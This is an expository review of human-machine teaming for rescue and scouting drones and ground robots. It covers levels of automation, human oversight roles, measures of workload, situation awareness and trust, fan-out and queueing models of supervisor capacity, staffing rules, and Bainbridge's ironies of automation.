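# Human-machine teaming in autonomous drones and non-lethal robots: how autonomy changes human roles and oversight

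## The division of work between people and machines

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and partly autonomous machines depend on each other to complete a shared task. The machines here are drones and ground robots that watch, carry, search, inspect, clear explosives or evacuate casualties. A fire brigade might send several drones over a forest to find a missing walker, or a bomb-disposal crew might drive a tracked robot up to a suspicious bag from behind a wall. "Non-lethal" describes the machine's job, so it includes the unarmed scouting drones that soldiers use. It does not refer to "non-lethal weapons" such as stun guns. The boundary is not sharp, since video from a scouting drone can go straight to an artillery unit, but the decision to fire raises separate questions of law and ethics. Armed drones are relevant only as evidence about their crews, who sit at similar control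 stations and watch similar video.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a particular task without step-by-step human commands. Because autonomy is specific to a task, a drone that holds its height perfectly may be unable to tell a walker from a tree stump. As machines take over more tasks, people move from piloting to supervisory control, in which they set goals and limits, watch the machine, and step in when needed while a computer does the steering. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks, in order: plan the work, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the outcome. Only intervening resembles piloting. The tasks also affect each other, because careless planning leaves more to monitor and correct later.

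The word "team" is disputed. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, reserve it for partners that communicate in both directions, swap tasks as the work changes and share an understanding of the situation. By that standard, a drone that picks out objects in its video for an operator is a tool, and in early 2024 they judged that no machine yet met every requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against using "teaming" and "assistant" at all, on the grounds that such words give pilots a wrong picture of what the equipment can do. The concern is reasonable, but a person and a machine that depend on each other still need a division of work, even if they don't meet the stricter definition of a team.

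### One flight, function by function

Suppose a rescue service sends a drone along a river to look for a missing person. The table divides that flight into six functions and shows who performs each under three arrangements.

| Function | A person flies by hand | The drone follows waypoints | The drone is one of a group with a shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Person, with control sticks | Autopilot | Autopilot on each drone |
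| Avoiding obstacles | Person, by eye or on video | Person, by choosing a clear route; some drones also stop by themselves | Each drone, which must also keep clear of the others |
| Planning the route | Person, during the flight | Person, mostly before take-off | Software, inside an area that a person sets |
| Interpreting images | Person | Person | Software marks possible sightings; a person checks them |
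| Deciding what to do | Person | Person | Person sets the goal and priorities; software allots the search tasks |
| Handling faults | Person | Drone returns if the radio link fails; a person handles the rest | Software handles routine faults and reassigns the work; a person takes the unusual ones |

Real systems combine features from different columns, and a crew can move between columns within one flight. Much of the waypoint column is old technology. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return after a lost link as proven and underused. With waypoints, the person makes the routing decisions earlier and with less information. Their hands are then free, but their eyes are as busy as before because someone still has to look at the river.

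Giving a machine a goal also leaves it to determine how to reach that goal. *AeroGen* (2026), which describes a system that uses a large language model to write drone programs, grades its test missions by how much the request leaves out. The simplest missions only require flying along a path. Harder ones state the goal and the main steps, and the hardest state only the goal, so the program has to determine how to search, how to use the sensors and when to switch between tasks. Somebody who writes "find the missing person" therefore hands over many small decisions without seeing them.

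The table's rows run roughly from easiest to hardest to automate. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, explained this ordering at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). With good sensors, engineers can fairly directly automate skills such as steering. Work that depends on rules is harder, work that depends on knowledge is harder still, and expertise under high uncertainty is hardest. AeroGen's goal-only missions are an attempt to automate work that Cummings then placed well toward the hard end. Handling a fault that no designer foresaw remains the hardest task to automate.

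### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for this division of work came from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, their sensors and their manipulator arms, and described ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000. In that later version, which Chen and colleagues reprint with small changes, the levels run as follows:

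1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
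9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone and takes no account of the person.

The steps between levels are uneven. From level 7 to level 9, the machine does the same work, but the person knows less about it. The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when a distracted supervisor doesn't respond, because the machine needs approval to act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6 unless the supervisor stops it.

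Designers had tended to give a task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who merely watch automation lose awareness and skill.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. One search drone might point its thermal camera and mark warm spots automatically, then wait for a person to choose where it goes. Another might send raw video for its operator to interpret, and fly itself to any coordinates the operator enters. On a single scale, both drones could fall in the middle, although the first operator judges spots the drone has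 already marked and the second has to search the raw video.

The main objection to a single scale is that it hides which function the designers automated. The Defense Science Board called such scales counter-productive for design. It said they direct attention to the computer instead of the collaboration between person and computer, and suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when the division of work shifts from phase to phase. Cummings said that engineering students take the numbers literally and will design to level five if someone tells them it exists.

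*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extends the criticism by separating two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, a machine's competence to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more competence than their controllers let them use, because the consequences of a mistake would have been too serious. A machine with wide freedom and little competence has the opposite and more dangerous problem. Because a machine can rank high on one measure and low on the other, levels of autonomy do not form a reliable order.

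Regulators have kept the levels and applied them function by function. JARUS (2023), an international group of aviation authorities that drafts recommendations for drone rules, assesses the automation of each function separately. A summary in EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* works through airspeed:

- At level 0 the pilot sets the throttle with no speed reading.
- At level 1 the display adds the current speed and its limits.
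- At level 2 the pilot commands a speed and the machine works the throttle.
- At level 3 the machine chooses the speed while the pilot supervises.
- At level 4 it also alerts the pilot if the speed breaches a limit.
- At level 5 nobody expects the pilot to monitor or intervene.

The same drone can be at level 4 for controlling airspeed and level 0 for interpreting its images. In "follow me" flight, a drone trails a moving person, and sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles each have their own level.

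The FAA's framework does not number its categories. It treats automation as something designers apply to tasks rather than to aircraft, and it classifies each automated task by whether a pilot must monitor it and whether a pilot could do it instead. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot perform the task. "Supervised" automation performs the task while a pilot monitors it. "Alternative" automation needs no supervision while it runs, but the pilot can still do the task and may have to in some conditions. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot cannot do the task, so the automation must handle every condition it could meet.

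This reply answers the complaint about hidden functions but is much weaker against the complaint about collaboration. A person supervises the whole aircraft at once, and the FAA warns that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk. Bradshaw and colleagues add that automating one subtask creates new coordination work around it, which a list of separate levels will not include. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Levels are adequate for describing a design, but using them to predict human performance requires evidence.

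### Five oversight roles

An oversight role is a way of checking a machine, and the roles differ mainly in when the check happens.

The most direct arrangement is for a person to approve an action before the machine takes it. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes DroneResponse, a system of rescue drones being developed with emergency responders. When a drone with a low autonomy setting detects a possible victim, it sends the sighting to a person and starts tracking only after the person confirms it. The person can also request more pictures from other heights and angles, and their answer goes to all the other drones.

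When a person watches with a veto instead of approving each action in advance, the machine acts unless the person intervenes. For example, a DroneResponse drone that has found a victim, with no other drone or rescue unit nearby, automatically switches off its return-to-launch function so that it can stay. A person who disagrees can switch the function back on, but the drone stays if nobody is paying attention.

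Someone who handles exceptions need not watch until an alert arrives. EU Drone Port's example is the "drone-in-a-box", a surveillance drone that flies from its own shelter while a person remains available. JARUS calls this arrangement "manage by exception", and the machine has to detect the problem. Aviation psychologists, however, use "management by exception" for the veto at level 6, where the person has to notice the problem, and "management by consent" for approval.

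Before a flight, a crew can set limits by drawing a boundary on the map, fixing a maximum height and choosing the battery level at which every drone must turn back. The software then enforces these limits. After several flights, an inspection company might review its logs to find out why one drone keeps breaking off near the same pylon. Such a review depends on the right records. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design for governing robots while they run, which logs what the software proposed, what the rules allowed, what the robot did and why anyone intervened. The design also lets people pause a robot or take direct control, so that watchers and reviewers can do more than observe.

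People usually sort these roles into "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by the person's causal role, although they are often treated as degrees of the same thing. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. Someone who must approve an action is therefore in the loop, while someone who can veto it is on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that Baum and Laux's taxonomy also divides on-the-loop oversight by time into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory forms, which match watching, later review and advance limits fairly well. Exception handling can fall into either category. If a drone hovers until someone answers its alert, that person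 is in the loop for that decision, but if the drone carries on without an answer, they are not.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves a machine's outputs without checking them provides no meaningful oversight, and that an attentive person on the loop may do better. They would even say that oversight itself is an on-the-loop role. Most writers on drones still count approval as oversight, which is harmless as long as nobody takes an approval as proof that the person checked the output.

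Approval can fail when people are short of time. Chen and colleagues report that most airline pilots in a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter preferred to give consent in normal conditions, but preferred a veto when they were busy or short of time. In Olson and Sarter's 2001 simulator experiment, pilots under time pressure often missed conflicts before consenting, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Later drone simulations comparing consent with veto gave inconsistent results. Other roles have weaknesses too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who monitor a system become less vigilant over time, and that people who set objectives and review overall performance discover individual harms late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details,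 while someone who sees every step may miss the important one among hundreds. It recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, their workload and whether the system recovers.

### Measuring workload, situation awareness and trust

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. A task can overload an operator or, like a long uneventful patrol, underload them. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, the operator also compares these factors in all fifteen possible pairs, each time picking the one that contributed more to the load. The overall score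 is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how often the operator picked each factor, though many researchers skip the weights. The index is inexpensive and easy to use, but it is collected only after the task, and a single score can hide two frantic minutes among forty quiet ones.

Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness has three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A person supervising four drones might notice that one battery reads 30 per cent, realise that this drone is the farthest from base, and expect it to turn back before it finishes its sector. Drone crews can struggle at the first level. A speaker in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, from the same 2018 workshop, blamed narrow fields of view, poor imagery, cameras that often point away from the direction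 of flight, and difficulty working out where the drone is.

Endsley's own test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Which drone will reach its boundary first?", then scores the answers against the simulator's record. The score is objective, but a real flight cannot be frozen, and participants may learn from the questions what to watch. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no freeze. People rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The usual score is understanding plus available attention minus demand. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, so a high SART score alongside a low SAGAT score may simply mean that a confident operator missed something.

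Sensors can monitor operators without interrupting them or relying on self-reports. *Research Considerations and Tools for Evaluating Human-Automation Interaction with Future Unmanned Systems* pairs questions about workload, fatigue and awareness with eye tracking, which records continuously. Heart rate and brain activity can be used in the same way. These measurements are hard to interpret, however. Pupils widen with mental effort but also when the room gets darker, and an operator can look at a battery gauge without taking in the number.

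Trust is the hardest of the three to pin down. John Lee and Katrina See, in 2004, defined it as an attitude: the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal in conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. Chen and colleagues prefer to talk about calibration, the match between how far people rely on a machine and how reliable it is. They cite a simple rule for it from Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), under which the operator should intervene only if

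P(operator is correct) > P(machine is correct).

If a drone's software identifies people correctly nine times in ten and its operator does so eight times in ten, the operator should usually not override the software. Following this rule requires operators to judge their own accuracy, which people are bad at.

Researchers measure trust in automation with questionnaires. One common checklist, by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000, has twelve statements about matters such as reliability and suspicion. Researchers need to measure behaviour separately, because a questionnaire score alone is a poor guide to what an operator will do. Compliance is acting on an alert when it sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well while the system stays silent. An operator can do one without the other. In a 2007 experiment by Beck and colleagues, 84 per cent of participants who knew that an automated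 detection aid outperformed them still tended not to use it. Work from the early 1990s suggests one reason, which is that operators chose manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automation. Rickli and colleagues, reviewing later research in 2024, still found people prone to both over-trust and under-trust.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models are the easiest evidence to produce. They can estimate fan-out, the number of machines that one person can run at once, and show how the estimate changes with the assumptions, but their results depend on what is assumed about human attention. Laboratory experiments can establish causes, because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest constant. They also dominate the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies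 by O'Neill and colleagues, which found that most were lab-based, with limited application to the real world. A participant who spends an hour with simulated drones and knows that something will probably go wrong poorly represents a night-shift supervisor who has seen nothing go wrong for months.

Field exercises include dropped radio links, mud and tired crews, but usually have too few runs to separate one cause from another. Records of daily operations can show that an arrangement works at scale under a particular set of rules, though flight counts do not show how close anyone came to missing an alert. Surveys and interviews can uncover some of these near misses, along with workarounds that were never logged, but only what operators remember and will admit. Accident investigations reconstruct a single failure in more detail than any other source, often minute by minute. They cannot give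 a failure rate without a count of the flights that the same crew completed safely with the same display and habits.

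## Models of how many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working, was first used to compare control interfaces. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* used it as one measure of how much a robot can do with limited attention from its operator. Later researchers used the same formula to predict how many drones a person could supervise, a harder test because the formula ignores what happens when two machines need help at once.

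### Fan-out

When an operator stops attending to a robot, it usually works well for a while. Then it meets an obstacle, drifts off course or runs out of instructions, and its performance falls. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can be left before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Each machine therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it. Dividing the whole cycle by the operator's part gives the number of machines that fit:

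FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A drone that can search alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so one operator can run ten, a number called the fan-out. This works only if no two drones need help at the same time and the operator never pauses. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, therefore treats fan-out as an upper bound for independent, identical robots and a useful guideline for designers.

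The tenth drone counts as working if it keeps making progress during the intervention. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide a robot's active time by its interaction time, and active time includes any part of the intervention during which the robot makes progress. A car moves while its driver steers, so the "+1" holds. A drone that hovers while its operator draws a new route makes no progress, so only nine of the ten drones are productive during that time.

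Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time (IT) into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. Giving the instruction usually takes the least time. The first two parts take longer as the fleet grows, because there are more robots to choose between and more situations to keep apart. The formula treats IT as fixed, so the larger the fleet, the more it overestimates how many robots one person can supervise.

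Olsen and Wood tested the equation with simulated robots in a maze. Eight people competed for prize money, each using up to 18 robots to find ten targets. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them active. The average was 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around them. In a second competition with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Fan-out therefore depends on the environment as well as the robot, so a drone with a high fan-out over open farmland may have a lower one in a forest.

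Olsen and Wood calculated about the same interaction time for all three types, as expected with identical controls. The equation failed when fan-out was close to one, because people steering a single robot almost continuously worked differently from people dividing their attention. Neglect time was also hard to measure. Timing robots that ran alone gave figures that were too high, since real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle.

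Fan-out can also rise while the robots get less done. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, the number active rose from 1.6 to 4.4, because slow robots run longer before they need help. But multiplying the number of active robots by their speed shows that the slower group covered only a little over half as much ground.

### Waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends needing help without getting it:

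FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time (WT) arises when the operator is finishing another task, when other machines are ahead in the queue, or when the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell classify the first two as queueing and attribute the third to lost situation awareness. A machine also waits while the operator thinks about it, but they count that delay as part of IT. An average wait of 20 seconds lowers the estimate for the same drone from 10 machines to 270/50 + 1, or 6.4.

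The formula handles delays in noticing a problem better than it handles queueing. If an operator sits idle for 20 seconds without noticing that a drone has stopped, those seconds are lost, and each drone takes up 50 seconds of the operator's time. But while a drone queues, the operator is helping another drone, and the formula already includes that work in the other drone's interaction time, so adding the queueing time counts the same time twice. Queueing time also depends on the number of drones, which is what the formula is supposed to find. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

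In one experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission, with one of four kinds of computer help. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, while waits for a busy operator averaged 35. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, in which the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People whose computer recommended changes to the schedule did worst. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them, and their predicted capacity fell below the four drones they already had. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but they give reason to doubt that an operator with free time will notice a problem promptly.

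A later NASA simulation isolated the queueing delay. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 military drone pilots avoid other air traffic while controlling one, three or five aircraft. When an alert concerned a single aircraft that the pilot was not looking at, the pilot took an average of 15.1 seconds to begin avoiding the traffic. When two alerts came together, the second aircraft waited 29.9 seconds, roughly twice as long, because the pilots dealt with the conflicts one after the other.

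### The supervisor as a queue

Queueing theory can show how delay grows as a fleet expands, which a fixed waiting time cannot. It suits a job that increasingly resembles answering calls. In 2010, Chen and colleagues expected that battlefields with hundreds of unmanned vehicles would need "call center approaches". The simplest queueing model, M/M/1, has a single server who handles one request at a time. Requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average.

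Suppose that each drone asks for help once every 20 minutes on average and that each request takes 30 seconds on average. One drone then occupies 2.5 per cent of the supervisor's time, and 40 drones would occupy all of it. If ρ is the fraction of time that the supervisor is busy, the average wait before help begins is

wait = 30 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

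| Drones | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over two minutes | Average wait if waiting drones make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 30 s | 7% | 23 s |
| 28 | 70% | 70 s | 21% | 46 s |
| 36 | 90% | 270 s | 60% | 90 s |

Increasing the fleet by 80 per cent, from 20 drones to 36, multiplies the average wait by nine. At 39 drones, still within the limit of 40, the wait would be almost 20 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A supervisor here would reach that level with 28 drones. The model does not include the drop, so its supervisor works as quickly 90 minutes into a rush as at the start of a shift.

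The last column corrects an inconsistency in the simple model. With 36 drones, M/M/1 implies that about nine are waiting or getting help at any moment, yet new requests arrive as if all 36 were flying normally. If a stopped drone makes no new requests, and its 20 minutes start again only after it gets help, the average wait falls to about 90 seconds and the supervisor is busy 82 per cent of the time. The correction makes little difference when the supervisor is lightly loaded. At high loads it shortens the queue, but this is not much of a gain because it happens partly through stopped drones doing no work.

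Waits also grow when interventions vary in length. If every intervention took exactly 30 seconds, the waits in the third column would halve. In practice, confirming a new altitude might take five seconds and diagnosing a strange vibration several minutes, during which any other machine that needs help has to wait.

### When many drones need help at once

All these waits depend on drones needing help independently of one another, but weather and radio failures can affect many drones at once. A gust front can push every drone in an area off course within a minute, as strong wind did to a drone-show fleet in Melbourne in 2023, and a failed transmitter can cut off a whole fleet.

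If 20 drones each need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the last one waits nine and a half minutes. The average wait is 4 minutes 45 seconds, compared with 30 seconds in the table. The supervisor may be busy only half the time over a full shift, so the workload record would not show these delays. If no drone can safely wait more than two minutes, one person can cover only five drones in a failure that affects them all.

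Software that ranks the requests does not necessarily help. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose system displays whichever camera shows the most movement. In a wind storm, it keeps displaying trees waving in the car park. Similarly, software that ranks drone alerts by distance off course could make a drone with a failing motor hard to pick out among those the wind is pushing around.

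A fleet's size should therefore depend on what its drones do while nobody is helping them. A long wait only delays drones that can hold position or land safely, but it leads to the loss of drones that need a decision before their batteries run out. Lost communications are worse than wind in this respect because the supervisor may be unable to help at all. Automatic return reduces the danger but can bring the whole fleet back to one landing site at the same time.

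### Group commands and better autonomy

One person can supervise more drones by commanding them in groups. Suppose one 30-second order sends five drones to search together for 270 seconds. Fan-out is then ten groups, or 50 drones, and each order takes six seconds of the supervisor's time per drone. Group commands make it conceivable for one person to supervise a very large fleet. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes research in which one person supervised such a fleet, a swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial robots.

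Group orders do little, however, to reduce the time spent on individual faults. If each of those 50 drones also needs 30 seconds of separate help every 20 minutes, the faults alone require 125 per cent of the supervisor's time. The software has to handle most of these faults, by sending a damaged drone home and giving its area to a neighbour, before one person can supervise all 50. Members of a group also depend on each other, so fan-out, which describes independent machines, does not cover them.

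Better autonomy mainly lengthens neglect time (NT). For example, a drone that can find its own way around a tree no longer needs an operator's help to do so. But interaction time (IT) can rise too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons independently for long periods but accepts instructions only in formal logic, so that writing the instructions cancels out the time saved. More commonly, IT rises because automation removes the easy requests and leaves the hard ones, and because an operator who has not looked at a drone for an hour needs longer to understand its situation. If NT doubles from 270 to 540 seconds and IT doubles from 30 to 60, fan-out remains ten.

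Problems that are rarer but take longer to resolve can make drones wait longer for help even when the supervisor's average workload stays the same, an effect that is included in the queueing model but not in fan-out. Twenty drones that each need 60 seconds of help every 40 minutes keep the supervisor busy half the time, as do 20 drones that each need 30 seconds every 20 minutes. But the average wait is 60 seconds in the first case and 30 in the second, because each drone ahead in the queue takes twice as long to help.

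### Crews that share a fleet

*Teams* describes a proposal to ask how many people a fixed number of robots needs, rather than how many robots one person can supervise, if people can hand machines to each other. In an m:N arrangement, a crew of m people shares N machines. Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared the two basic ways to organise such a crew in a simulated urban search with 24 robots. In the "pooled" version, the team members shared control of all 24, and in the "sector" version each controlled half.

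In queueing models, drones wait less when operators share them as a pool than when each operator has a separate sector. If two people supervise 40 drones, with the same 30-second requests as before, and each has a sector of 20, the average wait is 30 seconds, and one person can be idle while drones queue for the other. If whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to 10 seconds, although each person is still busy half the time.

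But in a pool, people often help a drone that a colleague was looking after, and they have to work out what it was doing and what the colleague had planned. If this adds 10 seconds to each request, the average wait goes back up to 32 seconds, which cancels the benefit of pooling, and each person is busy 67 per cent of the time. With 72 drones between them, an extra 1.5 seconds per request would be enough to cancel the benefit. Awkward handovers therefore do the most harm to a crew that is already close to its limit, and a pool needs spare capacity and displays that make a drone's recent history obvious.

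Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found a similar trade-off in a series of simulations with experienced drone operators. Teams generally performed better than one person with the same number of machines. One person had the advantage when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team then had to put effort into coordination that a single operator did not need. The researchers list lost orientation, higher workload and less efficient conversation as drawbacks of switching between machines and video feeds.

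Fixed sectors avoid many handovers, but their boundaries need managing. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes two squads that flew survey drones in adjoining areas after Hurricane Michael in 2018. One squad entered an area that overlapped the other's, and both drones reached the overlap at the same time and height. One squad saw the other's drone and broke off its flight, but it was unclear whether the other squad had noticed. Pooling would not have solved the wind problem either, because with two people and 20 simultaneous requests, the last drones still wait four and a half minutes.

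### Murphy and Burke's staffing rule

Fan-out assumes that machines do the work and people deal with interruptions. In a disaster, looking through the camera is often the work. Robin Murphy, who has directed robot deployments at dozens of disasters, argues with Jennifer Burke that many such missions exist to give people a live presence somewhere they cannot go, so no advance in autonomy would remove the person. Their staffing rule for disaster robots is

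people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is a camera or other sensor that somebody has to operate or watch. A drone with one camera as its payload needs three people. *Robots to the rescue*, a 2015 article by the US National Science Foundation, gives their jobs as "one to fly, one to look and one to serve as the safety officer". Murphy's team got that number by analysing workload after Hurricane Katrina, when the Army thought one person was enough. Nobody could safely fly close to a damaged building and photograph it at the same time. Peschel and Murphy (2013), in *On the Human–Machine Interaction of Unmanned Aerial System Mission Specialists*, use the titles Pilot, Mission Specialist and Flight Director for the three formal roles they found in the drone literature.

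For ten camera drones, the rule requires 21 people, where the first fan-out example needed one. Much of the difference comes from the payload term. After floods in Texas in 2015, Murphy found that a 20-minute flight could produce around 800 photographs, each of which took at least a minute to inspect. Inspecting them all would take more than 13 hours, but NT and IT include none of that time because the drone needed no help while it took the pictures. The extra person watches the surroundings, including other aircraft, power lines and the crew themselves, which is another task that fan-out omits. People also help each other to interpret what they see. Murphy cites experiments in which two responders with one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder with the same robot.

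The rule gives the same answer however capable the drone is, which is a weakness. As autopilots improve, the case for one pilot per vehicle weakens faster than the case for someone to look at the images. The rule also describes a full crew, but actual crews vary. At the Kilauea eruption in 2018, two of Murphy's three squads had a pilot, a visual observer and a data manager, while the third had no data manager.

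Fan-out is the better guide when machines are alike, fly themselves, can wait safely for help and produce nothing that a person must watch live. Parcel delivery and routine mapping nearly meet these conditions. Murphy and Burke's rule suits flights near damaged structures or in unfamiliar conditions, where someone must interpret the video immediately and decide where to look next. Many searches fall between the two, and for those it makes sense to calculate the time needed for flying and for looking separately. If software on each of ten drones marks a possible sighting every two minutes and a person needs ten seconds to check it, checking takes 83 per cent of that person's time, not counting any help the drones need with flying.

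## Theories of what automation does to the person in charge

Psychologists have long argued that automation changes which skills supervisors keep, what they notice and what they believe about the machine. Fan-out and queueing models leave out these changes and treat the supervisor as someone who works at a steady rate. Most of the psychologists' theories are older than today's drones and came from factories, power stations and airliners, where people started supervising computers decades earlier.

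### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Mostly, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

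Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, knowledge of how the system behaves and awareness of what it is currently doing. Operators used to gain all three through routine work. An experienced plant operator could change a setting with a few movements, while a beginner overshot and corrected, making the process swing around its target. Because unused skills fade, someone who has watched an autopilot for a year may fly like a beginner again. They may also be unable to tell whether a lurch comes from a fault or from their own correction. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary flying.

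Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. A drone operator who has only ever set waypoints would lack them too. Supervisors also need to know what the system is currently doing. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to act immediately has no time to do this.

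Sustained monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. That is a rough figure from laboratory tasks, but the problem persists. In *The unseen hand*, a more recent article on drones, Marchbank quotes the human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs, who warns that people monitor automation poorly when little is happening and that a sudden emergency can startle them. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

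Bainbridge considered it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions as they happen when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than a person. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also argued that organisations may need to spend the most on training for their most reliable systems, because those systems give operators the least practice. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies.

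How far this applies to a drone depends partly on whether it can simply stop. Bainbridge saw little difficulty where automatic shutdown was simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as a counterexample. A small drone over an empty field is closer to the first case because it can land, which it cannot do over a crowd. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as when an autopilot keeps a drone level while a motor weakens. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, not gradually.

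Bainbridge's paper relied more on reasoning and examples than on measurements. Forty years later, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley judged its warnings still relevant and added five ironies specific to AI, including the difficulty of understanding AI and seeing its limits. Researchers could test Bainbridge's claim about skill directly by having half of a group of equally able pilots fly by hand every week while the other half only supervise, then disabling the autopilot in a gust after six months. If both halves recovered equally well, the claim would be wrong for that kind of flying.

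### The out-of-the-loop problem

A supervisor can lose track of a machine within a single flight, much faster than skills fade, which takes months. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris attributed the out-of-the-loop problem to lapses in vigilance, complacency, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. In their experiment with an automated navigation task, the shift to passive processing seemed the most likely reason for lower situation awareness.

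A person steering a drone notices a gust of wind when the drone doesn't respond to the stick as expected, but a person who is only watching has made no such prediction and misses it. Remote crews also lack many of the cues that would alert a pilot on board. Hobbs points out that they cannot smell smoke or feel turbulence. They therefore detect problems late, need more time to work out what the automation was doing and why, and take over in a hurry without fully understanding the situation.

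These delays add up. Suppose a drone is drifting towards a power line 30 seconds away. A pilot flying by hand might notice in 3 seconds and correct the drift in another 5. A supervisor who takes 12 seconds to notice, 15 to understand and 8 to correct needs 35 seconds, so the drone hits the line.

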